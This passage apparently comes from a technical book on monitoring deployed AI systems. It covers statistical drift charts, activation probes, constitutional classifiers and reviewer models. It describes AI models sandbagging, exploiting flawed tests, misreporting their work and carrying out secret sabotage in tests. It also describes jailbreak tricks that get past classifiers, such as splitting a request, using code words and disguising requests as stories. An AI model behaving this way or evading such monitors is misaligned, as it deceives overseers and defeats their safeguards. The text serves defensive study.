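These figures assume that replies are independent of each other, but in real traffic they often aren't. When the chatbot refuses a request, the user tends to rephrase it and be refused again. If replies come in groups of four with the same outcome, 10,000 of them carry as much information as 2,500 independent ones, and the true standard deviation is 0.28 points, twice what the operator assumed. The chart then behaves like one with *k* = 0.25 and *h* = 2.5, which according to SAS produces a false alarm every 14 hours. The operator can avoid this by estimating the spread from several weeks of actual hourly rates, with separate baselines for nights and weekends.

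The baseline also goes out of date. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that evidence about a system's reliability expires when the model, its documents or its tools change. An operator who updates the model has to measure a new baseline, which will include any fault the update introduced. The operator can reduce that risk by comparing the old and new versions on the same prompts before resetting the chart.

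### Ten thousand charts at LinkedIn

Before language models took over much of this work, companies mainly monitored models that ranked or predicted things, some with very large numbers of charts. *AlerTiger* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that LinkedIn had used on most of its production models for over a year. Each day, the system summarised every model's inputs and output scores, including averages and the share of values that were missing or set to a default.

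AlerTiger forecast each day's value, with upper and lower bounds, from the previous 14 or 28 days and the day of the week. It left out the three most recent days so that the forecast wouldn't quickly come to treat a fault as normal. A second stage, which LinkedIn had trained on examples labelled by the models' owners, estimated the probability that a deviation was a real anomaly. Further filters dropped problems that lasted less than two days, were small compared with the forecast's uncertainty, or affected a model with under 3 per cent of its product's traffic.

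In LinkedIn's own evaluation, on more than 1,000 models and 10,000 daily series, AlerTiger found all 18 labelled problems with 47 per cent precision. With every filter on, precision rose to 50 per cent, but it missed one problem, so recall fell to 94 per cent. The older forecasting method ARIMA, without filters, had 45 per cent precision and 94 per cent recall, so the neural network's advantage was modest. The recall figures cover only problems that model owners had recognised as concerning or had acted on, so a fault that nobody noticed would not have counted as missed.

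Xu and colleagues describe two cases, both of them data faults. In one, a redesign of the user interface changed the format of tracking data, and nine inputs to a model shifted at once. The team retrained the model on the new format. In the other, several of the most important inputs to a new model being deployed had the same default value for every member. Tests had not revealed the fault because the test data contained the real values.

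### Bets that an operator can check at any time

CUSUM limits how often false alarms occur on average, but it is certain to raise one eventually if it runs indefinitely. Anytime-valid tests can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often the operator checks the results or when they stop the test.

An e-process is like the running fortune of a gambler who bets repeatedly against the claim that nothing has changed. The gambler starts with £1 and bets at odds that would be fair if the claim were true, in which case the gambler gains nothing on average. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the claim is false. The payoff of each bet is an e-value, a non-negative quantity whose average is at most 1 if nothing has changed. If an operator raises an alarm when the fortune reaches 1/α, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, as *Online LLM watermark detection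 via e-processes* (2026) sets out. For α = 5 per cent, the threshold is £20.

Suppose the chatbot's operator bets that its refusal rate has risen from 2 to 3 per cent. Each refusal multiplies the fortune by 0.03/0.02 = 1.5, and each answered request multiplies it by 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99. If the true rate is still 2 per cent, the average multiplier is exactly 1. If it has been 3 per cent from the start, the fortune typically reaches £20 after about 1,350 replies.

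The bet has to suit the size of the change. If the rate rises only to 2.14 per cent, as in the CUSUM example, this gambler loses money and never detects the change, because the break-even point is about 2.47 per cent. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) shows the same problem with a true rate of 55 per cent and a bet on 80 per cent, where the test has no power even though the rate has changed. Spreading the stake over several possible rates is safer but detects the change somewhat more slowly.

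A second difficulty is that the gambler loses money while waiting for the rate to rise. After 10,000 ordinary replies, a gambler betting on 3 per cent has a few billionths of a pound left, and once the rate rises it takes almost 9,000 replies to get back to £1. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) stresses that a model usually runs well for a long and unknown time before something breaks. The operator can start new bets at regular intervals with fresh stakes, but then the guarantee covers only the average time between false alarms, as it does for CUSUM. Dividing a single stake among many starting times keeps the stronger guarantee but makes each bet slower to pay off.

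Conformal test martingales don't require the old and new rates to be specified. They rank each new score among all the scores so far, as in the p-value of 0.005 above. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, and the gambler bets that unusual ranks will come up too often. After a change, however, the new scores join the pool and gradually make later ones look ordinary. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* describes a remedy that compares every new score with a fixed reference set and subtracts a penalty for the set's limited size. *WATCH* (2025) develops a version with weighted ranks for monitoring AI systems after release.

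### Has the product changed, or the judge?

Most of these methods come from general statistics and have only recently been applied to language models. Xie proposes monitoring refusals, invented facts or fairness in the same way, but reports no experiments. The watermark work uses betting to test whether a text carries a hidden statistical mark, which is a different task from monitoring a product.

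*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) addresses a problem many operators of language models face. They use a second language model, the judge, to score their product's replies, and they investigate when the average score falls. But the judge may be a rented model that its provider updates without notice. A falling score can therefore mean that the product got worse or that the judge became harsher, and an operator who guesses wrong may roll back a healthy product or ignore a real fault.

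Li's solution is to have the current judge score a fixed set of examples, already scored by people, at regular intervals among the live replies. The product cannot affect these old examples, so if the judge's scores on them move away from the human scores, the judge has changed. One e-process tracks this gap and another tracks the product's scores. If both raise an alarm at about the same time, the operator blames the judge first, because its scores are no longer reliable evidence about the product.

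Li tested this on simulated streams of 1,200 items, made from two public datasets of assistant answers and summaries. The ordinary approach of repeating a standard test at every new observation raised false alarms on 75 per cent of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67 per cent from the other, compared with 3 per cent of each for the e-process. When Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the e-process detected the change in all 60 runs on assistant answers and 50 of 60 (83 per cent) on summaries. A close relative of CUSUM, calibrated on separate data, also kept false alarms low but detected the change in only 8 and 40 per cent of runs respectively.

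The method needs enough examples to detect a change of judge quickly. With 200 examples and one check for every five live items, it typically detected the new judge about 500 items after the change. With 50 examples and one check for every twenty live items, it found the change in only 4 of 60 runs. In another trial, with an artificially harsher judge, detection with the smaller set was so slow that most runs attributed the change to the product rather than the judge. The single-author preprint used real changes of judge, but Li built the streams and chose when the changes occurred, and no operator has reported using the method on live traffic. Farran's monitor for models that output probabilities was also slow in one respect, detecting local drift much more slowly than its competitors on a standard simulated benchmark.

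### Three faults in Claude, August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces weeks of complaints about degraded responses from its Claude models to three overlapping faults in the software and servers that ran them, rather than to users' inputs or the models' weights.

| Fault | What users could see | Models | From introduction to fix | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
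| Requests went to the wrong servers | Generally worse answers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September, with the last platforms fixed by 18 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Wrong settings for producing text | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September | Not given |
| A compiler bug | Badly chosen words | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August to 12 September | Not given |

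The first fault sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version of Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens (word fragments) at once. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the misrouted share peaked on 31 August. Routing was also "sticky", meaning that a user who reached a wrong server was likely to return to it with the next message. About 30 per cent of the people who used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, during the period had at least one message sent to a wrong server. Customers who reached Claude through other companies were much less affected. The misrouted share peaked at 0.18 per cent on Amazon's service and stayed under 0.0004 per cent on Google's.

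On 9 September, Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, recorded the company's first explanation, that the problem affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That was accurate for most of the month, but it gives a poor idea of how many people had trouble. If requests are routed independently and a constant 0.8 per cent go wrong, someone who sends 45 requests has a 30 per cent chance of at least one going wrong.

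The compiler bug had the most complicated history. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the serving software picks from the most likely ones. On some of Anthropic's chips, parts of this calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers. The mismatch could give different results for which token was most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped from the candidates. Engineers had added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they rewrote the code, believed they had fixed the cause, and removed the workaround. This exposed a separate bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens, which occasionally returned completely wrong results. The errors depended on how many requests were processed together and whether debugging tools were running, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic later replaced the shortcut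 with an exact calculation.

Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers make spot checks, and released new software to a small "canary" group first. It says the evaluations didn't capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The evaluation results were also noisy. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made the faults harder to reproduce. The three faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and together they looked like random variation. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

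The CUSUM figures help explain why averages were slow to show the first fault. Suppose, for illustration, that Claude normally succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks and that a misrouted request succeeds 10 points less often. With 10,000 scored tasks an hour, the hourly success rate has a standard deviation of 0.4 points. When the fault affects 0.8 per cent of traffic, it lowers the overall rate by 0.08 points, a fifth of a standard deviation, and the chart would take more than 139 hours on average to detect it. At 16 per cent of traffic, the drop is 1.6 points and detection would take about two hours. A separate chart for each group of servers would show the full 10-point drop from the first day, if the operator had recorded which server handled each request. Counting Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English prompts would be an even simpler check for the stray characters.

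Anthropic said it would make its evaluations more sensitive and run them continuously on the live service, and it added tests for unexpected characters. But Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar episode in spring 2026. This time the causes were in products built around the model, including Claude Code, and the main API was unaffected. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had once been idle for over an hour. On 16 April it added an instruction to write more briefly. Each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule, and the complaints again looked like ordinary variation at first. Weeks of internal testing of the brevity instruction showed no decline. Anthropic found a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation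 only when it ran a broader set during the investigation.

InfoQ (2026) reports that in this second episode an outsider, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from studying code first towards editing it straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her analysis, but the symptoms match closely. Because she measured what the agent did before it edited anything, she could detect a change even in sessions where the final code passed its tests. There is no comparable outside measurement for the 2025 faults, and the traffic shares come only from Anthropic.

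### When the number and the harm come apart

A chart can stay flat during a serious failure. If the chatbot starts refusing 50 harmless medical questions an hour and stops refusing 50 requests an hour for help with phishing, its refusal rate stays at 2 per cent. Li found a similar problem in the simulations, where a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a moderate decline confined to one topic, while separate monitors for each topic did. Splitting the data more finely helps in such cases, but it requires more charts, which produce more false alarms.

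No amount of splitting is enough to detect the rarest failures. If one reply in a million gives a customer somebody else's bank details, a sample of 10,000 replies an hour contains one about every four days. A single such reply makes no visible difference to any average, so the operator will find it only by checking individual replies for bank details.

A chart can also move when nothing is wrong. If a school district signs up and its pupils ask the chatbot to do their homework, which the chatbot's rules forbid, the refusal rate may settle at 2.3 per cent. The chart will raise an alarm within about four hours, although the chatbot is doing what its operator intended. Someone still has to read a sample of the new refusals to find that out.

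## Checking every exchange with activation probes and classifiers

The operator has to check every exchange to catch failures too rare to show up on a chart, and the obstacle is cost. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out that having a second model of similar ability read everything could double the operator's bill. Two cheaper checks, activation probes and text classifiers, can run on all traffic. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal numerical activity instead of its text. A text classifier is a separate language model, usually smaller than the one it monitors, that judges what the user and the model write.

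### From activations to a score

When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers, the activation vector *h*. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

*z* = *w*·*h* + *b*.

The function *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) turns the score *z* into a probability. In a toy example with *h* = (2, −1, 0.5), *w* = (1.5, 0.5, −2) and *b* = −0.5, the score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 1 and the probability is about 0.73.

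To train the probe, engineers run labelled examples through the model, keeping its weights fixed, and save the activations. Software then adjusts *w* and *b* to reduce a penalty, which is −ln *p* for a harmful example and −ln(1 − *p*) for a harmless one. If *p* is 0.73, the penalty is 0.31 for a harmful example and 1.31 for a harmless one.

The probe needs little extra computation because the model already computes *h*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate text classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

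### Turning many scores into one

The probe scores each token in a prompt and has to pool those scores into one. Suppose a prompt of 100,000 tokens contains a harmful passage of 50 tokens that score +8 each, while all the others score −2. The average is −1.995, almost the same as the −2 a harmless prompt would get. The maximum is +8, which reveals the passage.

The maximum score, however, depends on a single token. If one harmless token in a million scores high enough to trigger an alarm, and token scores are independent, taking the maximum raises a false alarm on 0.02 per cent of harmless 200-token messages and 59 per cent of harmless 900,000-token prompts.

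*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) introduced a compromise for probes called *max of rolling means*, which averages the scores in every window of, say, ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average. A window with one score of +8 and nine of −2 averages −1, while ten harmful tokens in a row that each score +8 still average +8.

An attention probe learns how much weight each token deserves. If *y*ⱼ is the processed activation of token *j*, the probe uses one learned vector, *q*, to set the weights and another, *v*, to set the scores:

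score = Σ e^(*q*·*y*ⱼ) (*v*·*y*ⱼ) / Σ e^(*q*·*y*ⱼ).

This is still an average. Even if each harmful token in the example had 100 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 50 together would have under 5 per cent of the total weight, and the pooled score would be about −1.5.

### The Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built monitors to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such requests can closely resemble defensive security work and ordinary programming. The team trained most of its probes on 3,175 short prompts and conversations, then tested them on data that included prompts nearly a million tokens long, made by surrounding a request with public code.

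The team chose each probe's threshold on separate data by minimising a weighted error, in which flagging an ordinary prompt counted ten times as much as missing an attack. The "disguised attacks" below are attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story.

| Monitor | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
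| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax probe (sum of 20 maximums) | 82.1% | 0.0% | 38.5% | 38.14% |
| Attention probe with rolling windows | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 1.7% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written prompt | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

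The first and fourth rows show both pooling problems near their worst. Training on long prompts solved the attention probe's problem but made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations no longer fitted in the chips' memory. The rolling-window probe did nearly as well after training only on short prompts, and the team selected it for further experiments. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly has a language model rewrite programs and keeps the best ones, tried about 2,500 designs and found one that also relies on maximums. Its search used feedback from some long prompts, so its result is weaker evidence that a good design makes long prompts unnecessary.

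The probe's design matters less when training and test data are similar. The team also tested probes on 12 public classification tasks and measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The best designs had a median AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.944 for plain logistic regression, which is essentially a linear probe.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both have lower weighted errors than any probe in the paper's table, although the paper claims at one point that a probe outperformed all the language models. It is fairer to say that the best probes came close, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

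Even a good probe raises too many false alarms to be the only basis for refusing a request. The rolling-window probe flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary short prompts and missed 8.6 per cent of short attacks. If 100 of a million prompts were attacks, it would flag about 91 of them along with 7,000 harmless prompts, so only 1.3 per cent of the flagged prompts would be attacks.

Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the probe with Flash in a cascade. The cascade uses the probe's result when its score is very low or very high, and sends the remaining prompts to Flash. It had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide and overlap. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8 per cent in one place and about 3 per cent in another.

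Google has since deployed probes to detect cyber misuse in its public Gemini products. The paper reports that its findings informed this deployment but includes no error rates from it. It also reports that its techniques do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic started with text classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes training them from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what is allowed and what isn't. The constitution allows explaining school chemistry, for example, but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals.

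A model without safety training writes requests that fall under each rule, followed by harmful and harmless answers. Software creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and by adding known jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get past a model's safeguards. Another model generates new attacks, and contractors supply harmless conversations. To cover a new danger, the developer adds a rule and generates more examples.

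One classifier reads the prompt, and another reads the answer as it streams to the user. After each token, the answer classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Delays matter because the system can't take back what the user has already read. During testing, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and one apparent success in bypassing the classifiers depended on this error.

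The published results come from two different systems. The first was a prototype that 183 active participants attacked for an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would extract detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused about 44 per cent of traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unviable as a commercial product.

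The second system was usable. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and it added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. In automated tests on chemical weapons, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent, but the participants had never attacked this version.

Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025 (The Decoder, 2025). According to *Constitutional classifiers*, an unofficial copy of the company's account, four of the 339 participants passed all eight levels, and one of them had a universal jailbreak.

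Willison (2025) objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks, since a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions also exposes a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert needs reliable help with nearly every step of a weapons process. If a process has ten independent steps and an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer to each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6 per cent. But attackers can retry and pool their methods, and someone with training may need help with only one step. The focus on universal jailbreaks therefore suits the danger from novices much better than that from experts.

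### Reading the question and the answer together

Further testing exposed a weakness in judging prompts and answers separately. An attacker could scatter a request in harmless-looking pieces, or have the model answer in code words that made sense only when read with the prompt. These tricks also made the model less capable. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74 per cent to 32 per cent, and another cut it to 49 per cent.

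Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It was harder to fool but needed 50 per cent more computation than the old pair. They next put a smaller text classifier in front of it, which passed about 10 per cent of traffic on to it. The small classifier still had to read everything and accounted for about 77 per cent of the remaining computation, so they replaced it with a linear probe in the final version.

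This probe must score an answer while the model is still writing it, although its training labels describe only whole exchanges. Suppose two conversations begin with the same chemistry lesson and only one goes on to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50 per cent during the lesson. Cunningham and colleagues instead give most weight to the highest-scoring tokens, so the probe can rate the lesson harmless in both conversations. They also average scores over 16 tokens during training to suppress isolated spikes.

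In the final version, the probe sends suspicious exchanges to a text classifier, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. Anthropic ran it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 in "shadow" mode, which records decisions without enforcing them. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of the traffic to the classifier.

| System | Compute (separate classifiers = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attack queries | Traffic refused |
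|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small, then large exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe with text classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious weakness here means an attack that, on more than five of eight questions, drew at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The saving in compute is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because so few weaknesses were found. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up 3.7 weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance alone. The final system's single weakness is no evidence of improvement over the exchange classifier's rate.

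Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports an 87 per cent drop in refusals, from 0.38 per cent in early 2025 to 0.05 per cent. The drop is only about 32 per cent when measured from the 0.073 per cent in the table, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.05 per cent counts every flagged query, including any that deserved refusal, so the precision is unknown.

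No tester in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the last two systems. However, according to a footnote, experts outside the programme did find some for the two-stage version without a probe, using automated tools and substantial effort. The paper thanks the British and American government AI institutes for testing various versions but does not report their results separately. Bengio and colleagues are more pessimistic about the field as a whole, and warn that developers are distributing dangerous biological and chemical capabilities behind safeguards that people can "consistently" get around.

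Anthropic accepted more false alarms with Fable 5, released in June 2026, than with earlier models. It widened what its *Fable safeguards jailbreak framework* calls a "safety margin", the harmless and low-risk requests that the classifiers block on purpose to be surer of catching harmful ones. Flagged requests go to a less capable model instead of being refused, so a false alarm disrupts the user less. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* cites Anthropic's figure that this happens in under 5 per cent of sessions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that a later classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

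### Choosing between a probe and a text classifier

| | Activation probe | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Almost nothing beyond running the model | A second model has to process the text |
| Speed | A score as soon as the model processes a token | A short delay for the second model |
| Explanation | A number, and the tokens that raised it | A number; a general model can also write reasons, which may be wrong |
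| New model version | Usually needs retraining | Can often carry over |
| Labels | Sometimes fewer than a hundred | Usually a large synthetic set |
| Who can run it | Someone with access to the activations | Anyone with access to the text |

Each of a probe's weights applies to a particular position in one model's activations, and after an update that position may carry different information. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) proposes describing each activation by its similarity to the activations for a fixed set of texts. One experiment used 600 training prompts as this set. If the activations for those texts relate to one another in similar ways in the new model, a probe trained on the similarities could work there too, even though the raw activations have changed.

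The number of labelled examples a probe needs depends on what it detects. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered AUROC by only a few hundredths for probes that detect high-stakes situations or harmful replies. For probes that judge whether the model followed its instructions, AUROC fell by as much as 0.21. Pure guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, so a drop of 0.21 can make a monitor useless.

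An operator with access to the activations can use a probe and a text classifier together. On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe combined with a small text classifier stopped more jailbreaks than either alone or than two text classifiers together. The probe's scores also correlated less with the text classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other, which suggests that the probe and the text classifier make different mistakes. The team tuned the combination's weights on the test data, which inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

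Anthropic also argues that attackers will find a model's internal activity much harder to manipulate than its output. The Gemini results are a reason for caution, because rewriting attacks as stories got 42 per cent of them past the rolling-window probe but only 21 per cent past Flash, which read the text.

### What a probe actually detects

A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of training examples, which may not be the behaviour its designers wanted to detect. If every harmful example mentions hacking tools and no harmless one does, the probe can score perfectly by detecting the topic. Developers almost always train probes on synthetic examples, so a probe may even learn to detect the style of the model that wrote the examples.

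Operators can test for this by collecting harmless cases that share the suspected correlate. Kramár and colleagues included security questions that resemble attacks, such as requests to explain a historical data breach. Their rolling-window probe flagged 6.7 per cent of these, about ten times its rate on ordinary prompts, so the topic influences the score. But the probe flagged a far higher share of real attacks, so it must also detect something else. Flash, which had the full text, flagged 14 per cent of the same questions. Operators can also train a simple word-counting classifier on the same examples. If it does as well as the probe, vocabulary alone may explain the result.

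Another test is steering, in which researchers add a multiple of the probe's direction *w* to the activations while the model is writing and observe whether its behaviour changes. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tried this with probes for hallucinations, the invented facts that models state as true. Steering along the probe's direction corrected no hallucinations in any of the seven models. In every model above 410 million weights, measuring how confident the model was in its own words detected hallucinations better than the probe did. The probe, however, could give a warning before the model had written anything.

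A probe can still be useful when steering along its direction fails to change the behaviour. The direction may be one of several that the model uses at once, or it may only correlate with the behaviour without causing it. But a probe that relies on a correlate can fail without warning if an attacker learns to avoid the correlate, or if an update to the model breaks its connection with the behaviour. The operator therefore has to repeat the tests with look-alike cases on each new version of the model, including cases where the behaviour occurs without its usual signs.

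## Reviewing reasoning and long sequences of actions

When the coding agent deletes a database, a probe may produce a high score, but the score won't show whether the customer asked for the deletion three hours earlier. Finding that out requires reading the transcript. A reviewer model is a language model that reads another model's transcript and judges whether it shows unwanted behaviour. It takes far more computing power to run than an activation probe. OpenAI still runs one on almost all tool-using traffic of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, although the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the computing power required as significant.

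### What the reviewer reads and what it returns

The operator gives the reviewer a transcript and a written policy. The transcript can include the user's request, the agent's chain of thought, its tool calls and their results. The policy describes the unwanted behaviour and what doesn't count as an instance of it. In one of OpenAI's tests, a reviewer had to judge whether an agent had realised that a tempting server was a trap. Under the reviewer's instructions, a general suspicion of being in a test was not enough. Without that rule, the reviewer could have flagged any agent that mentioned a test.

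OpenAI's reviewer sorts misbehaviour into 11 categories and scores its severity from 0 to 4. Most cases are mild, such as claiming success too confidently. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI says it has seen level 4 only in false alarms and in artificial cases made to test the monitor.

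A severity score lets the operator count mild cases weekly and interrupt serious ones immediately. But two reviewers may disagree about what a reasonable user would object to, so the operator needs a set of transcripts that people have already scored. When a provider replaces the judge, the operator can use the same set to check for the kind of drift Li found.

A task that runs for days can produce more text than a reviewer can read at once. Suppose a transcript has 2 million tokens and the reviewer can take 200,000. The software must then split the transcript into windows, and it needs 11 if consecutive windows overlap by 20,000 tokens. With a 1 per cent false positive rate per window, and independent errors, a harmless transcript has a 10.5 per cent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99^11). Splitting can also hide a problem. If the agent opens a password file in the second window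 and uploads it in the ninth, no window contains both actions.

The reviewer can instead write notes after each window and carry them into the next. Useful notes would list the user's restrictions, any passwords the agent has seen and any actions a safeguard has blocked. Notes leave things out, so the reviewer also needs a way to search the full transcript when something later looks suspicious. The agent's progress reports are a poor substitute for these notes, because an agent that misreports its work to the user may misreport it there too.

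### Actions, reasoning or both

| What the reviewer reads | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Actions: inputs, tool calls, results and answers | Openly destructive acts | Whether a bad result was deliberate |
| Reasoning: inputs and chain of thought | Plans and motives | Acts that need little or no written reasoning |
| Both | Most of what either reveals | Harm that looks legitimate throughout |

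Reviewing a model's actions alone may not be enough to detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. A capable model that gives a wrong answer on purpose can produce the same output as a weak model that can't answer correctly.

Early results strongly favoured monitoring a model's reasoning. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper, tested monitors on o3-mini in coding tasks where the model could score well by exploiting flaws in the tests. Monitors that read the model's reasoning could be far more effective at catching this than those that saw only its actions and outputs. GPT-4o worked as a monitor despite being weaker than o3-mini, which matters because operators may need to supervise models more capable than any reviewer they trust.

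In later sabotage tests on Astra, however, monitors that could see the actions did much better than those limited to the reasoning. OpenAI had instructed the model to secretly sabotage a copy of its systems. A highly sensitive reviewer with the full record caught nearly all the successful sabotage, but a specialised reviewer missed at least one case.

### Why the reasoning is worth reading

In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why a chain of thought can reveal what a model is doing. The group includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

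One reason is that transformers, the design behind nearly all leading language models, must use the text they write as working memory for any long enough series of dependent steps. For each token, information passes upward through a fixed stack of layers, and it can return from a later layer to an earlier one only if the model writes a token and reads it back. People can usually understand this text because models first learn from human writing.

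The other reason is propensity, meaning that models often write out their reasoning even when a task doesn't require it. This can expose misbehaviour on easy tasks, but training or information about the monitor could change the habit.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the necessity argument. Some of the reasoning has to appear in the text, but the incriminating part might not. Dangerous actions also don't always require much reasoning. For example, an agent with permission to delete a production database can do it in one command.

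The paper also warns that readable reasoning may not last. Models trained only for correct results may drift away from ordinary English, and developers may adopt designs that reason in lists of numbers instead of words. The paper recommends that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

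OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), published that December, introduced 13 evaluations with 24 test environments. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour. The evaluations are of three kinds:

- Intervention tests change something in the agent's input, such as adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the answer.
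- Process tests use problems with few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem, and ask which steps the agent took.
- Outcome-property tests ask the monitor to predict something that can be checked separately, such as whether the agent's code cheats.

The main score is called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines it as sensitivity times specificity, which in terms of recall *r* and false positive rate *f* is

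g-mean² = *r*(1 − *f*).

A monitor that flags everything or nothing has a g-mean² of 0, and one that flags half of cases at random scores 0.25. One with 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false positive rate would score 0.89. Because g-mean² ignores the base rate, an operator can't use it alone to work out how many false alarms staff will face.

An agent might have given the hinted answer anyway, so intervention tests also need to estimate how often the hint changed the answer. Suppose an agent chooses answer B in 6 of 30 runs without a hint and in 21 of 30 runs with one. The hint raises the rate of B answers from 0.2 to 0.7, so it accounts for about 71 per cent of the B answers in the hinted runs (0.5/0.7). A perfect monitor should find no influence from the hint in the other 29 per cent.

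Chance can produce what looks like such an effect. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces an apparent fall in monitorability during one training run to this problem. The test was meant to detect sandbagging, but late in training the model hardly sandbagged any more, and the score increasingly reflected ordinary mistakes. The team now uses 60 per cent of the runs to decide whether a question shows a real effect and the other 40 per cent to calculate the score. It reports no result if fewer than a tenth of the questions qualify.

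In the December study, OpenAI found most leading reasoning models fairly easy to monitor, though one test of flattery gave very low scores. Monitors that read the reasoning did much better than those limited to actions and answers in almost every setting. Three other results concern how developers build and run their models:

- **Reasoning length.** Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor.
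- **Reinforcement learning.** This is training that rewards successful attempts. In two large training runs, monitorability rose early and then changed little. Two runs can't settle what happens at larger scales.
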